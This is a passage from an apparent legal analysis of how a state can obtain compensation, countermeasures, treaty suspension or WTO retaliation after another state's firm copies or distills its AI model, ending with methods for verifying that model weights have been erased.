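The International Law Commission says satisfaction can also include an inquiry, or disciplinary or criminal action against the people responsible. An inquiry into how the firm obtained M might be more useful to A than an apology, because it could reveal who else has a copy. Under Article 37, satisfaction must not be out of proportion to the injury or humiliate the responsible state, so A can't use it to punish B.

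### What courts award for stolen trade secrets

Domestic courts have more experience of valuing stolen technology. The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, lets a court award the owner's actual loss, plus any gain to the wrongdoer not already counted in that loss. The court may instead award a reasonable royalty, roughly the licence fee that a willing owner and user would have agreed. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add exemplary (punitive) damages of up to twice the amount already awarded.

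In *Motorola v. Hytera*, the Chinese radio maker Hytera hired three engineers from Motorola in Malaysia, who took thousands of confidential files with them. A jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million. The trial judge reduced this to $543.7 million by removing the $73.6 million Hytera had saved on research, along with the exemplary damages based on that amount. The award already included Hytera's profits, which would have been smaller if Hytera had paid for the research, so awarding both would have counted the same gain twice.

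In 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the trade secret award of $135.8 million in compensation, based on Hytera's profits, and $271.6 million in exemplary damages. It sent the remaining $136.3 million, awarded for copyright infringement, back to the trial court to be reduced because it included profits from sales outside the United States.

Awarding saved development costs is controversial even when the owner isn't also claiming the wrongdoer's profits. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), another federal appeals court overturned such an award of about $285 million. TriZetto had lost only about $8.5 million in profits, its secrets had kept their value, and an injunction already prevented Syntel from using them again. The same reasoning would apply to M-1 after deletion, since A's developer would still have M and the firm would no longer have M-1.

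### Why the rule between states is narrower

International law measures compensation by what the claimant lost. The International Law Commission describes Article 36 as purely compensatory and rejects punitive damages even for the gravest breaches, such as aggression. The International Court of Justice said in 2018 that compensation should not be punitive or exemplary. When several states are responsible, Article 47, in the text reproduced by the Centre for International Law, limits their combined compensation to the injured state's damage.

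Motorola's home state could not have obtained the $407.4 million trade secret award under this rule, because two thirds of it was meant to punish Hytera and the rest was based on Hytera's gain. The state would have had to prove which sales Motorola lost.

A's developer still has M and does not need to replace it, so A would probably struggle to argue that the firm's saved development cost is the cost of replacing what the firm took. Britain did recover the replacement cost of a destroyer, £700,087, in the Corfu Channel case, but it had lost the ship.

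*Chorzów* gives A a better argument, because it requires payment of "a sum corresponding to the value" of restitution when restitution is impossible. If the firm keeps M-1, A can argue that deletion would have restored A's exclusive control over M, and that the cost of building such a model is evidence of that control's value. A tribunal might use this cost as an upper limit on a licence fee, since a firm would not normally pay more for a licence than it would spend building the model itself. It probably would not award the full amount. States that want a stronger deterrent can make saved development costs recoverable in their treaty.

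### The sums for M-1

The following figures are invented. A's developer lost $40 million in sales because of M-1, net of what it would have spent to make them. A four-year licence to make and sell M-1 would have cost $60 million. The firm saved $190 million by fine-tuning M instead of training its own model. These add up to $290 million, but that total counts some value twice.

The licence fee and the lost sales are alternatives, because the developer would never have had both. If the firm had bought a licence, it would have paid $60 million and could lawfully have taken the same customers. If it had neither bought a licence nor committed the breach, the developer would have made the $40 million in sales but received no fee. The fee also overlaps with the saved development cost, because a firm that paid $60 million for a licence would have saved only $130 million.

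Between states, compensation depends on whether A would have agreed to license the firm. If A would have agreed, the developer lost a $60 million fee. If A would have refused because M is dangerous, the developer lost no fee, only $40 million in sales. A state that controls a model for security reasons may therefore have the strongest claim to deletion but a smaller claim to money.

Suppose the firm has used M-1 for two years when the tribunal gives its judgment. The developer lost $25 million of the sales in those two years and expects to lose the other $15 million if the firm keeps M-1. Deletion would prevent the future losses, so the developer could claim only $25 million for lost sales, or $30 million for two years of a four-year licence. If the firm had to pay the full $60 million licence fee and also delete M-1, it would be paying for two years in which it could not use the model.

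| Rule | Firm keeps M-1 | Firm deletes M-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Between states, if A would have allowed a licence | $60 million | $30 million |
| Between states, if A would have refused a licence | $40 million | $25 million |
| American trade secret law, before exemplary damages | Up to $230 million | $25 million to $215 million |

The American figures can include both the lost sales and the saved development cost, since the lost sales are the owner's loss and the saved cost is the firm's gain. The lower figure for cases after deletion follows the reasoning in *Syntel*, and the higher one assumes that a court still awards all $190 million. With exemplary damages, the largest possible award is $690 million.

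The tribunal would then adjust the interstate figure. Suppose A would have refused a licence and the firm deletes M-1. A could add the $12 million it paid contractors to the $25 million in lost sales. Interest on the lost sales at 4%, the pre-judgment rate the International Court of Justice used in 2018, would add about $1 million if the losses were a year old on average. If the tribunal then took a fifth off the total because the developer had stored M carelessly, A would receive $30.4 million.

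### Compensation for M-3

Compensation matters more for M-3, because nobody can delete most of the copies. Multiplying the 40,000 downloads by M's price of $10,000 would give $400 million, but that would overstate A's loss, because most people who download a free model would never have bought an expensive one. If A could show that 200 of M's customers had switched to M-3, the loss would be nearer $2 million.

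A would also have to show that M's outputs helped cause the switch, since 95% of M-3's training text came from elsewhere. Training small models with and without those outputs could provide some evidence. If the outputs clearly mattered but nobody could say how much, B might have to pay for the whole loss. In the *Zafiro* case, the crew of an American ship caused a substantial part of the damage to British property, and unknown people caused the rest. The tribunal could not separate the two shares, so it held the United States liable for everything, but it refused to award interest because others were also responsible.

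## Countermeasures and the suspension of treaty benefits

Suppose the tribunal has ordered B to have M-1 deleted and to pay A $30.4 million, and B has let the deadline pass without doing either. If the judgment came from the ICJ, A can take it to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto a response, as the United States did in 1986 after losing a case to Nicaragua. A itself will probably have to put pressure on B. What A may do depends first on whether the step it is considering would breach a duty it owes to B.

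### Pressure that breaches no duty

Retorsion breaches no duty, so A can use it without showing that B did anything wrong, without giving notice and for as long as it likes. *Countermeasures*, which collects the International Law Commission's commentary on Articles 49 to 54 and later decisions about them, gives as examples of retorsion embargoes, the withdrawal of voluntary aid and limits on diplomatic contacts.

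A treaty can turn the same act into a breach. The Netherlands suspended development aid to Suriname after a crackdown on the opposition there in December 1982. A treaty entitled Suriname to the money, so the Dutch government needed a legal justification, and argued that the crackdown had fundamentally changed the circumstances. A should therefore read its treaties with B before cutting anything off.

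Most of the American steps over Chinese AI in 2026 look like retorsion.

| Step | Duty it might breach | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Public accusations and a diplomatic message about distillation | None | Retorsion at most |
| Temporary block on foreign access to two Anthropic models | Probably none | Unfriendly but lawful, and aimed at all foreigners |
| Licences for remote use of advanced chips | Possibly trade rules | Probably retorsion |
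| Proposed ban on federal use of Chinese models | Probably none, since trade rules largely exempt public purchasing | Retorsion, if it becomes law |
| Proposed freeze on distillers' property | Possibly general rules on the treatment of foreign companies | Probably retorsion, if it happens |

The chip rule is the hardest to classify. WTO rules generally forbid restrictions on exports of goods, and China began a WTO case over American limits on chip shipments in December 2022. But the November 2026 rule concerns renting chips over the internet, which is a service, and the WTO's rules on services mostly protect foreign suppliers rather than foreign customers. If China established a breach, the United States would rely on the security exception. The United States could not easily call the rule a countermeasure, because it has not accused China of breaching an obligation owed to it.

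China threatened "resolute countermeasures", as Chen and Li reported, but its commerce ministry did not say what they would be. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 uses the same word for refusing visas, freezing property and banning transactions, and many such steps would be retorsion. If China wanted to go further and break a treaty, it would have to show that the United States had first broken international law, which American retorsion, however hostile, would not do.

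Retorsion works only if A still gives B something that A is free to withdraw. States with close relations have usually turned most of their valuable exchanges into treaty rights, so the closer A and B were before the dispute, the sooner A will need a legal justification for withholding benefits from B.

### What a countermeasure must aim at

Suppose A has promised in a research agreement to give B's public universities $30 million of computing time a year. If A stops, it breaches the agreement. Under Article 22 of the International Law Commission's text, the breach is not wrongful towards B if it qualifies as a countermeasure. The agreement stays in force, but A has an excuse for not performing it.

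Article 49 allows A to take countermeasures only to induce the responsible state to comply with its duties of cessation and reparation, not to punish it. During a long dispute with the United States over the sugar trade, Mexico taxed soft drinks containing sweeteners other than cane sugar. When two American producers of corn syrup, Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle, challenged the tax, Mexico defended it as a countermeasure. The arbitrators rejected that defense in 2007 because Mexico had not enacted the tax to make the United States comply with the two countries' trade agreement. A can protect itself by stating, in the decision that suspends the computing time, that it will restore the time once B has had M-1 deleted and has paid.

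State A may use countermeasures to obtain compensation as well as deletion. The International Law Commission reasoned that a state could otherwise end its breach, refuse to repair the damage and face no countermeasures. But if State B deletes the weights and pays, and refuses only to apologise, State A would almost certainly have to end its countermeasures.

The measure must also target B alone. If A shares the computing centre with state C under another treaty and cuts off C's researchers too, A remains liable to C. People and companies have no claim merely because they lose business, and the Commission accepts that some may go bankrupt, but they may have a claim if the measure breaches rights of their own. In *Corn Products v. Mexico* (2008), another case about the soft drinks tax, the arbitrators held that the trade agreement gave investors their own rights, so a countermeasure against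 the United States could not excuse breaching them. So if A seized the firm's subsidiary in A in breach of an investment treaty, the firm might win compensation even though A was entitled to act against B.

A state that takes countermeasures based on its own judgment that another state has broken the law does so at its own risk. If it is mistaken, nothing excuses its own breach. The tribunal's finding removes that risk for A, but a later tribunal could still decide that A's response was excessive or of a forbidden kind.

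### Notice, and cases still before a tribunal

Under Article 52, A must call on B to comply, notify B that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. A can do all of this in one letter. The International Law Commission does not require a new demand if A has already made its claim clearly, as it will have done in several years of litigation.

A can act before giving notice if it needs to preserve its rights. Suppose B's treasury holds $200 million in a bank in A and begins moving the money out. If A gave notice first, there might be nothing left to freeze. A temporary freeze would fit the exception for urgent measures, but A would have to consider separately whether the account is immune, especially if it belonged to B's embassy.

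A can't take countermeasures, and must suspend any it has already taken, if the wrongful act has ceased and the case is pending before a court that can make binding decisions. Whether the act has ceased depends on the disputed question of whether keeping M-1 is a continuing breach. This bar applies if the breach ended when the training did, but not if the breach continues for as long as the firm keeps the file.

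The Commission assumed that a court that could hear the case could also order interim protection, which would make countermeasures unnecessary. A dispute is not pending before an arbitral panel until its members are appointed, so B can't block countermeasures merely by agreeing to arbitrate. The bar on countermeasures also ends if B does not take part in the proceedings in good faith. The Commission's examples include ignoring an interim order and refusing to accept the final decision.

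A therefore has a strong legal basis for countermeasures if B refuses to carry out a final judgment. If the tribunal has ordered deletion but is still calculating compensation, A should ask it for an interim order before taking countermeasures. If B ignores that order too, A could take them without waiting for the tribunal to finish.

### How much pressure is proportionate

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question.

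The Arbitral Tribunal's *Case concerning the Air Services Agreement of 27 March 1946* arose from a dispute over whether an airline could switch to a smaller plane mid-route. In 1978 the American airline Pan Am planned six flights a week from the US West Coast to Paris, with passengers changing in London from a Boeing 747 to a 727. France refused permission because its agreement with the United States mentioned such changes only on French or American territory. On 3 May French police surrounded a Pan Am plane at Orly airport and sent it back to London with its passengers still aboard.

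The United States proposed arbitration the next day. On 31 May its aviation regulator ordered a halt to Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles via Montreal, to last as long as France barred Pan Am's service. The halt was due to begin on 12 July, but the two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July and the order never took effect. The International Law Commission's commentary describes the measure as though it had suspended the flights, which makes the case look like a stronger precedent for actual retaliation than it is.

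The arbitrators unanimously advised that the United States had been entitled to act as it did. They said comparing the airlines' losses was not enough, because France's position also threatened a principle that the United States had written into air agreements with many other countries. They admitted they could judge proportionality only very approximately, and found the American measures not "clearly disproportionate". Paul Reuter, one of the three, accepted the conclusion but recorded serious doubts about whether the American response was proportionate.

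The Arbitral Tribunal also warned that countermeasures can escalate a conflict, and called them "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". It approved of the American offer to arbitrate, which suggests that A should keep offering B a way to settle.

The ICJ was stricter in *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of locks and dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned most of its share of the work, and Czechoslovakia, which had almost finished its own, built a substitute called Variant C on its territory. From October 1992, Variant C diverted 80 to 90% of the river's water for Czechoslovakia's use.

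The Court accepted that Hungary had broken the treaty and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work. Variant C was still not a lawful countermeasure, because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share. Hungary's earlier consent to a diversion did not justify this one, since Hungary had agreed only to a joint project. The Court did not treat the building work itself as a breach, because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned it if the two sides had reached agreement. By the same reasoning, A may draft the regulations and prepare the equipment for a countermeasure before it has a right to use them.

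The two cases suggest that A should choose a measure close to the subject of the dispute and avoid seizing anything that A and B own together. Taking over a jointly run centre for testing AI models would resemble Variant C, while withholding A's own computing time would be more like the American order. The International Law Commission does not require A to suspend a related duty, but thinks a related measure is more likely to be proportionate.

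The sums still matter. B owes $30.4 million, and A's developer loses another $7.5 million in sales for every year that the firm keeps M-1. If A withheld $30 million of computing time a year, the cost to B would exceed the combined debt and lost sales after about 16 months. The law does not require A to stop at that point, and if M-1 can find flaws in power station software, A can point to a danger far greater than the lost sales. If the breach is mainly financial, A should reduce the measure or be ready to explain why it continues. Cancelling every air link with B, at a cost of $2 billion a year, would be very hard to defend in either case.

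### Reversibility and the duties A must keep

Under Article 49, A should as far as possible choose measures that let it later resume its own duties. Suspending computing time is a better choice than letting companies in A make unlicensed derivatives of B's listed models, because A can restore computing time in an afternoon. Allowing such copying is the most obvious reply to B's breach and would mirror it exactly, but the companies would still have the derivatives after B complied, and A would then face the same deletion problem as B.

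Article 50 bars countermeasures that breach certain duties. A may not threaten or use force. In *Guyana v. Suriname* (2007), arbitrators rejected Suriname's attempt to justify a military threat as a countermeasure. A must also respect fundamental human rights, the humanitarian rules against reprisals and other peremptory norms, rules so basic that states can't contract out of them. If hospitals in B ran on an AI service that A had promised to supply, A should not cut it off. A UN committee on economic and social rights has similarly distinguished between pressing a country's leaders and inflicting suffering on its most vulnerable people.

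A must follow any procedure for settling the dispute, even one in the treaty that B broke. It must also respect the inviolability of B's diplomats, embassies and archives. If B kept a copy of M-1 on a computer in its embassy, A could not send police in to erase it. A could expel the diplomats involved, which is retorsion, or withdraw some of their other privileges as a countermeasure.

States can exclude countermeasures by treaty, as the members of the European Union have done among themselves. A state negotiating a derivation treaty should hesitate to accept such an exclusion unless the treaty provides another way to enforce its rules.

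Once B has fully complied, Article 53 requires A to end the countermeasures at once. A may restore benefits in stages before then.

### Whether A could destroy M-1 remotely

A might itself break into the firm's servers and delete M-1. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, accepts that countermeasures can take the form of cyber operations. Her example is a state that tries to disable the computers criminals are using to attack it with ransomware, where another state is responsible for the attack or for failing to stop it. Deleting M-1 goes further, because the file is not being used to attack anyone and its destruction would be permanent.

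States disagree on whether such an operation would need a legal justification. Britain's Attorney General argued in 2018 that international law has no specific rule of sovereignty prohibiting cyber operations that fall short of unlawful intervention. On that view, a covert deletion might not breach international law. France said in 2019 that an unauthorised intrusion into its systems could violate its sovereignty. Most governments that have published a position treat sovereignty as a binding rule, so A should assume it would have to justify the operation as a countermeasure.

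Countermeasures may not breach the prohibition on force. Erasing one file probably would not count as force, but an operation that wrecked machinery or cut off a hospital might. If it did, it could not be justified as a countermeasure.

The required purpose is a more serious obstacle. A countermeasure must be meant to push B to comply, but an operation that deleted every copy would carry out the judgment in B's place. In 2005, a WTO panel in the soft drinks dispute observed that the International Law Commission had written of inducing compliance, not enforcing it. A could answer that deleting one copy would press B to have the others deleted and to pay. That answer is plausible only if B still has something left to do afterwards.

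Reversibility may not be decisive. Article 49 concerns whether A can resume performing its own duty, and A could go back to respecting B's sovereignty the next day. A can also argue that the firm has no right to a file that the tribunal has ordered it to delete. But the Commission warns that irreparable damage to the responsible state could amount to punishment, and the firm's servers may also hold customer records and lawful models. The ICJ left the question open in 1997 because it had already rejected Variant C as disproportionate.

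A temporary measure would be easier to defend. A might encrypt M-1 where it is and offer the key to a neutral party, or make the servers unusable until B agreed to talks. Either step would also preserve the evidence. However, if any of the servers were in state C, A would have no legal excuse for breaching its obligations to C.

The need for secrecy creates a further difficulty, because a warning would give the firm time to move the file. Dias argues that the existing rules are flexible enough to allow covert and rapid responses, and A could rely on the exception for urgent measures. That exception is harder to invoke if B has openly held M-1 for two years and shows no sign of moving it.

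Temporary interference could qualify as a countermeasure after B has defied a final judgment, but permanent destruction probably could not. States that want this option should write it into their treaty. The draft superintelligence agreement already includes such a clause, and B's consent to it would settle most of the sovereignty question.

### Countermeasures by states that were not injured

A may be too small to put pressure on B by itself. Suppose that ten states, including A, B and D, have joined a treaty against the spread of dangerous models. Even if D has lost nothing through M-1, it can demand under Article 48 that B stop. It is much less clear whether D may breach its own obligations to B to support that demand.

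One argument for letting states respond to breaches that did not injure them is that they have done so for decades. In 1981 the United States and other Western countries suspended landing rights for Polish and Soviet airlines after Poland imposed martial law, disregarding the notice periods in their air agreements. In 1982 European states, Australia, Canada and New Zealand restricted trade with Argentina at Britain's request, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands. Another argument is that allowing only the injured state to respond would be unfair, because a powerful state could then break its promises to weak ones with little to fear.

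Opponents of a wider right to countermeasures point out that most of these states were Western and that several avoided claiming a right to countermeasures. When European Community members suspended a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia in 1991, they relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, as the Dutch had done over Suriname. In 1998 Britain first planned to give Yugoslavia the year's notice that their aviation agreement required, but then banned flights immediately, saying that President Milošević's government had forfeited its right to notice "on moral and political grounds". Custom becomes law only if states act in the belief that the law permits or requires it, and these explanations are weak evidence of that belief. A wider right would also let any state appoint itself an enforcer, and ten separate responses could easily add up to a disproportionate one.

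In 2001 the International Law Commission found no clearly recognised right to take collective countermeasures, meaning countermeasures by states that were not themselves injured. It left the question open in Article 54, which preserves only the right to take "lawful measures". Governments remain divided. In 2019 Estonia's president endorsed collective countermeasures against cyber operations, while France rejected them. Dias concluded in 2024 that there was still not enough evidence to establish the right, although support had grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

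D can help without settling this question. It can use retorsion and, according to Dias, can also assist A's own countermeasures, as long as the assistance does not itself breach a duty. For example, D could give A technical advice or replace the goods that A stops buying from B. States drafting a treaty could provide that, after a finding of breach, every party may suspend listed benefits to the state responsible.

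### Suspending a treaty after a material breach

A could instead suspend the derivation treaty, in whole or in part. A countermeasure excuses A from performing a duty that remains in force, but a valid suspension lifts the duty while the suspension lasts. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows suspension only after a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The definition depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the damage. In a treaty about derivation, the duty to prevent unlicensed derivation is plainly essential.

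The ICJ held in *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* that only a breach of the treaty itself can justify ending it under Article 60. A can therefore suspend the derivation treaty under that article for B's failure to control the firm, but not the research agreement, which B has not broken. A would have to withhold the computing time as a countermeasure.

Suspending the whole derivation treaty would be a mistake, because during the suspension B would have no treaty duty to stop its firms from deriving models from A's. A should suspend only the parts that benefit B, such as licensed access to A's models or shared safety research. Article 60 allows this partial suspension, which leaves B's duty to prevent derivation in place. What B owes for its past breach remains due even if A ends the treaty.

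The procedure is slower than for countermeasures. Under Article 65, A must notify B of what it proposes and why, then wait at least three months unless the matter is especially urgent. A may go ahead if B does not object. Otherwise, the two must seek a solution through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means, and B can drag out each of these. In the meantime, A could take countermeasures if it meets their separate conditions.

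Hungary's experience shows the danger of acting too early. On 19 May 1992 it gave notice that it would end the Danube treaty six days later, relying partly on the construction of Variant C. The Court held that the notice was premature, because Czechoslovakia did not breach the treaty until it diverted the river that October. The Court added that Hungary had prejudiced its right to terminate by breaking the treaty first. A should therefore check that it has complied with the treaty itself. It should also avoid waiting too long, since under Article 45 a state can lose the right to suspend if it knows of the breach but acts as though the treaty still applies in full.

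Not every state has joined the Vienna Convention, and the United States has never ratified it. The Court treated Article 60 as largely reflecting customary law, so states outside the Convention can rely on it too. It was more cautious about Article 65, saying that the procedure reflects a general duty of good faith and that how much notice is required depends on the case.

A can do less on its own if the treaty has more than two parties. If the treaty is with B alone, A may suspend or terminate it. In the ten-state treaty, the nine other parties can suspend or terminate the treaty with B only if they all agree, so a single ally of B can block this. Acting alone, A may only suspend the treaty between itself and B, and only if the breach has specially affected it. A can probably show this, since the firm built M-1 from A's model.

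D must meet a harder test. It may suspend the treaty for itself only if the treaty is of a kind where a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party". Disarmament agreements are the usual example, because each state gives up weapons on the understanding that the others will too. A treaty that restrains the spread of dangerous models could also qualify, but not one that mainly protects developers' licence fees.

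Some duties also can't be suspended towards one party only. If the treaty requires each state to store its listed models securely, A can't store M securely for eight states and carelessly for B.

### Trade retaliation with the WTO's approval

The WTO has its own system, in which a member needs permission to retaliate. That system does not enforce other treaties, so A could use it only if B had also broken a WTO rule. The most promising rule is Article 39 of the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), which requires members to protect trade secrets. If B's courts refused any remedy for the copying of M's weights, A could bring a case about M-1. A would have much less chance with M-3, because lawyers still disagree about whether distillation takes a trade secret.

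A would first need a ruling that B had broken the agreement. If B then failed to comply within a reasonable time, Article 22 of the WTO's dispute rules would let A ask for permission to suspend "concessions or other obligations", such as its promise to keep tariffs low. The members grant permission unless all of them, including A, agree to refuse it. The suspension may not exceed the trade benefits A is losing, and arbitrators set the amount if B disputes it. The suspension should start in the same sector as the breach. A can move to another sector, or to another WTO agreement, only if measures closer to the breach are not practicable or effective and the circumstances are serious enough.

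Two small economies have won permission to suspend intellectual property duties owed to much larger ones. In the first dispute, Ecuador challenged the European Communities' restrictions on banana imports. The European Commission records that the United States, which also complained, asked to suspend concessions worth $520 million and received approval for $191.4 million. Ecuador asked to suspend $450 million in November 1999, according to *European Communities* (2017), a published version of the arbitrators' decision. Ecuador argued that taxing European goods would not work, since it bought too few of them to put pressure on Europe and needed many of those it did buy. The arbitrators partly agreed, but expected Ecuador to suspend concessions on consumer goods and wholesale services first, and intellectual property duties only for the remaining amount.

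The second dispute was *US – Gambling*, which Antigua and Barbuda brought because the American prohibition hurt betting companies based in Antigua. International Law Group's *World Trade Organization* notes that the arbitrator let Antigua respond to a breach of the rules on services by suspending intellectual property obligations. The arbitrator issued the award in December 2007. Raja's *DSB authorizes Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute* reports that Antigua did not obtain formal permission until 28 January 2013.

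| | Ecuador | Antigua and Barbuda |
|---|---|---|
| Amount it asked for | $450 million | $3.44 billion a year |
| Amount it received | $201.6 million a year | $21 million a year |
| Intellectual property duties it could suspend | Rights of performers, record producers and broadcasters; protected place names for products; industrial designs | Copyright, trademarks, industrial designs, patents and undisclosed information |
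| What it did | Never used the permission and gave it up in a settlement | No known use |

Ecuador used its permission to retaliate, which took effect in May 2000, as a bargaining tool. In 2001 it reached an understanding with the EC on new import rules, and a later WTO document confirms that the deal ended Ecuador's right to retaliate. Antigua has gained less. Crawford, in *The Online Gambling Conflict*, wrote in about 2014 that Antigua had not yet suspended anything, and the US Trade Representative's page, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, still lists the dispute as pending. Wohl, in *The Antigua-United States*, thought the threat gave small countries leverage but expected the suspension itself to be difficult and costly to manage.

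Antigua's permission is relevant here because it covers "undisclosed information", which includes trade secrets. A similar permission would let A stop protecting the secrets of B's AI developers, up to a fixed annual value. But someone would have to price each secret, and any that were disclosed could not be made secret again when the retaliation ended. Suspending copyright in B's films or software would be easier to measure and to reverse.

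The larger problem is getting a binding ruling. The WTO's Appellate Body has not had enough members to take a new case since December 2019, because the United States blocked appointments. WTO members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is unfinished. If B lost before the panel, it could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and A would never be able to ask for permission to retaliate. Existing permissions, such as Antigua's, are unaffected.

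A and B can avoid the deadlock by agreeing not to appeal or by sending appeals to arbitration. The EU, China and some other members have a standing arrangement for such arbitration. The United States has not joined it, so either side could block an ordinary WTO case between the United States and China.

The EU has gone further by changing its own law in 2021 to let it retaliate if it wins before a panel and the other side blocks the case by appealing without agreeing to arbitration. Air Services partly supports this. The tribunal said that countermeasures lose their justification if an institution ensures some enforcement of the rules, and not merely because proceedings exist. If the institution can no longer do that, the justification arguably returns. However, WTO members have promised not to retaliate without the organisation's permission, and nobody has released them from that promise.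 A should therefore prefer to suspend obligations outside the WTO agreements, where it does not need that permission.

### The four routes compared

A can combine these routes. One letter could contain the demand and offer to negotiate that Article 52 requires, and the notice of suspension under Article 65. A could then withhold the computing time during the three months. It should assess the combined effect of its measures on B, because several modest measures may together be disproportionate.

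| Route | Trigger | Procedure | Limits | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | None needed | None | Must breach no duty owed to B | Whenever A chooses |
| Countermeasure | B's wrongful act injured A, and B has not stopped or repaired it | Demand, notice and an offer to negotiate; urgent steps may come first | Proportionate, temporary, reversible where possible and aimed only at B; no force and no breach of the other protected duties | B's full compliance; earlier suspension if the wrong has ceased and a binding case is pending in good faith |
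| Suspension for material breach | B violated an essential provision of the same treaty | Notice and normally three months' wait; peaceful settlement if B objects | Covers only that treaty; with more than two parties, A alone may suspend it only towards B | A lifts the suspension, or the treaty ends |
| WTO retaliation | B lost a WTO case and did not comply in time | Permission from WTO members, with arbitration over the amount | No more than the trade benefits A is losing; same sector first where practicable | B complies, or the two settle |

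## Confirming that a known copy has been erased

Suppose B gives in. The firm shows A's inspectors a drive that holds M-1 and offers to erase it. The inspectors confirm it is the right file by checking its hash against the one recorded for the tribunal. They need better evidence of erasure than a sworn statement, because the firm would rather keep M-1 and B may not mind much if it does.

Deleting the file in the usual way is little evidence that its contents are gone. The computer normally removes only the entry that records where the file is, and the contents stay on the drive until something else overwrites them.

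### Overwriting, erase commands and furnaces

The usual American guide is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), or SP 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, Revision 2, replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. In its July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) distinguish three levels of erasure. "Clear" protects against someone who plugs in the drive and tries to read it normally. "Purge" also prevents recovery with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques but may leave the drive usable. "Destroy" prevents laboratory recovery too and makes the drive unusable.

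Overwriting a drive with ordinary write commands achieves only "clear", because many drives have more storage than their users can reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which users can reach 900 GB. If the inspectors overwrote all 900 GB and read it back, up to 124 GB of old data could remain. Repeating the overwrite adds little, and the draft advises against the old practice of overwriting drives as many as 39 times.

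Many drives also have a built-in erase command that covers the hidden areas, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer made it work. A also has to worry that the firm may have replaced the drive's internal software with a version that reports success and erases nothing. *Security of IoT Device* (2022), a study of flash memory, calls reading every physical block the most reliable check, but far too slow and expensive for normal use. A might still think it worth the money for one drive that held a controlled model.

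Physical destruction is much easier to watch. Melting a drive or burning it to ash destroys the data. Shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read, and a strong magnet does not reliably erase flash memory. Chandramouli and Hibbard would shred or pulverise drives only if they held the least sensitive data, because modern drives store so much in a small space.

The NIST guide is meant for organisations that want their own data gone. Under the draft, checking that the erasing tool finished without errors is normally enough, and elaborate sampling of the drive is unnecessary unless the organisation requires it. That is reasonable for a bank discarding old laptops. If the owner may be cheating, however, destroying the drive is the best of the ordinary methods because it depends least on the owner's equipment.

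| Method | What an inspector can observe | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | New data wherever the drive allows reading | That no old data survives in hidden areas |
| Built-in erase command | The drive's report of success | The manufacturer, and that nobody has altered the drive's software |
| Melting or burning | The drive going in and what comes out | That nobody copied the drive beforehand |
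| Cryptographic erasure | The destruction of one copy of a key | That no other copy of the key exists, and that the drive never held the data unencrypted |

### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erasure destroys the encryption key and leaves the encrypted data in place. If a drive has encrypted everything ever written to it, destroying the key makes the contents unreadable, typically in a fraction of a second. This may be the only practical method for rented cloud storage, because the customer can't reach the physical disks.

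Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft allows cryptographic erasure only if the owner encrypted the data before storing it and destroys every copy of the key, including backups and copies left with third parties. It rules the method out if anyone stored sensitive data on the drive and then switched on encryption without first erasing that data.

With cryptographic erasure, inspectors have to confirm that the key is gone instead of a terabyte of data. This is harder, because a common type of key is only 256 bits (32 bytes) long, and an engineer could write it on a slip of paper as 64 characters. The method is therefore nearly useless against an owner who wants to keep the data, though it suits one who wants to be rid of it.

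Erasing a copy by destroying its encryption key works much better if the firm never had the key. Suppose the inspectors encrypt the sealed copy of M-1 that the tribunal keeps as evidence, and a neutral party holds the only key. When that party destroys the key, the copy becomes unreadable, whatever the firm does with the encrypted file. Somebody should also destroy the encrypted file, because anyone who kept it could recover the weights if the cipher were ever broken.

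### Filling the memory with something else

Computer scientists have developed a test called a proof of secure erasure, which requires a device to prove that its memory is full of new data, leaving no room for the old. The test doesn't depend on the device's own report that the erasure succeeded.

The idea comes from *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010), which proposed it as a way to clear malicious software from small sensors. In the simplest version, the verifier (here, the inspectors' computer) generates as many random bits as the device can store and sends them to the device, which writes them across its whole memory and then returns them. Random data can't be compressed, so a 1 TB device that returns 1 TB of it correctly must have stored all of it. Under the exact definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle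 Attackers* (2019), every successful run must include a step at which the device's entire writable memory equals a value in the verifier's memory.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik had the device return a short keyed checksum of the random data instead. The key is the last bits of that data (at least 128 of them), so the device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, and by then it must already have stored everything else. A plain hash wouldn't prove erasure, because the device could compute it piece by piece as the data arrived, discarding each piece and keeping M-1 in memory.

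The verifier can also check a random sample of blocks. If a cheating device has failed to store a fraction f of the data, t random checks will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − f)^t. In Perito and Tsudik's example, f = 1% and t = 512, which gives about 99.4%. (Their paper prints 99.94%, apparently a slip.) This probability does not depend on the total amount of memory, which makes sampling attractive for large systems.

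On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds and computing the checksum took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the method.

### A challenge that fits in a few bytes

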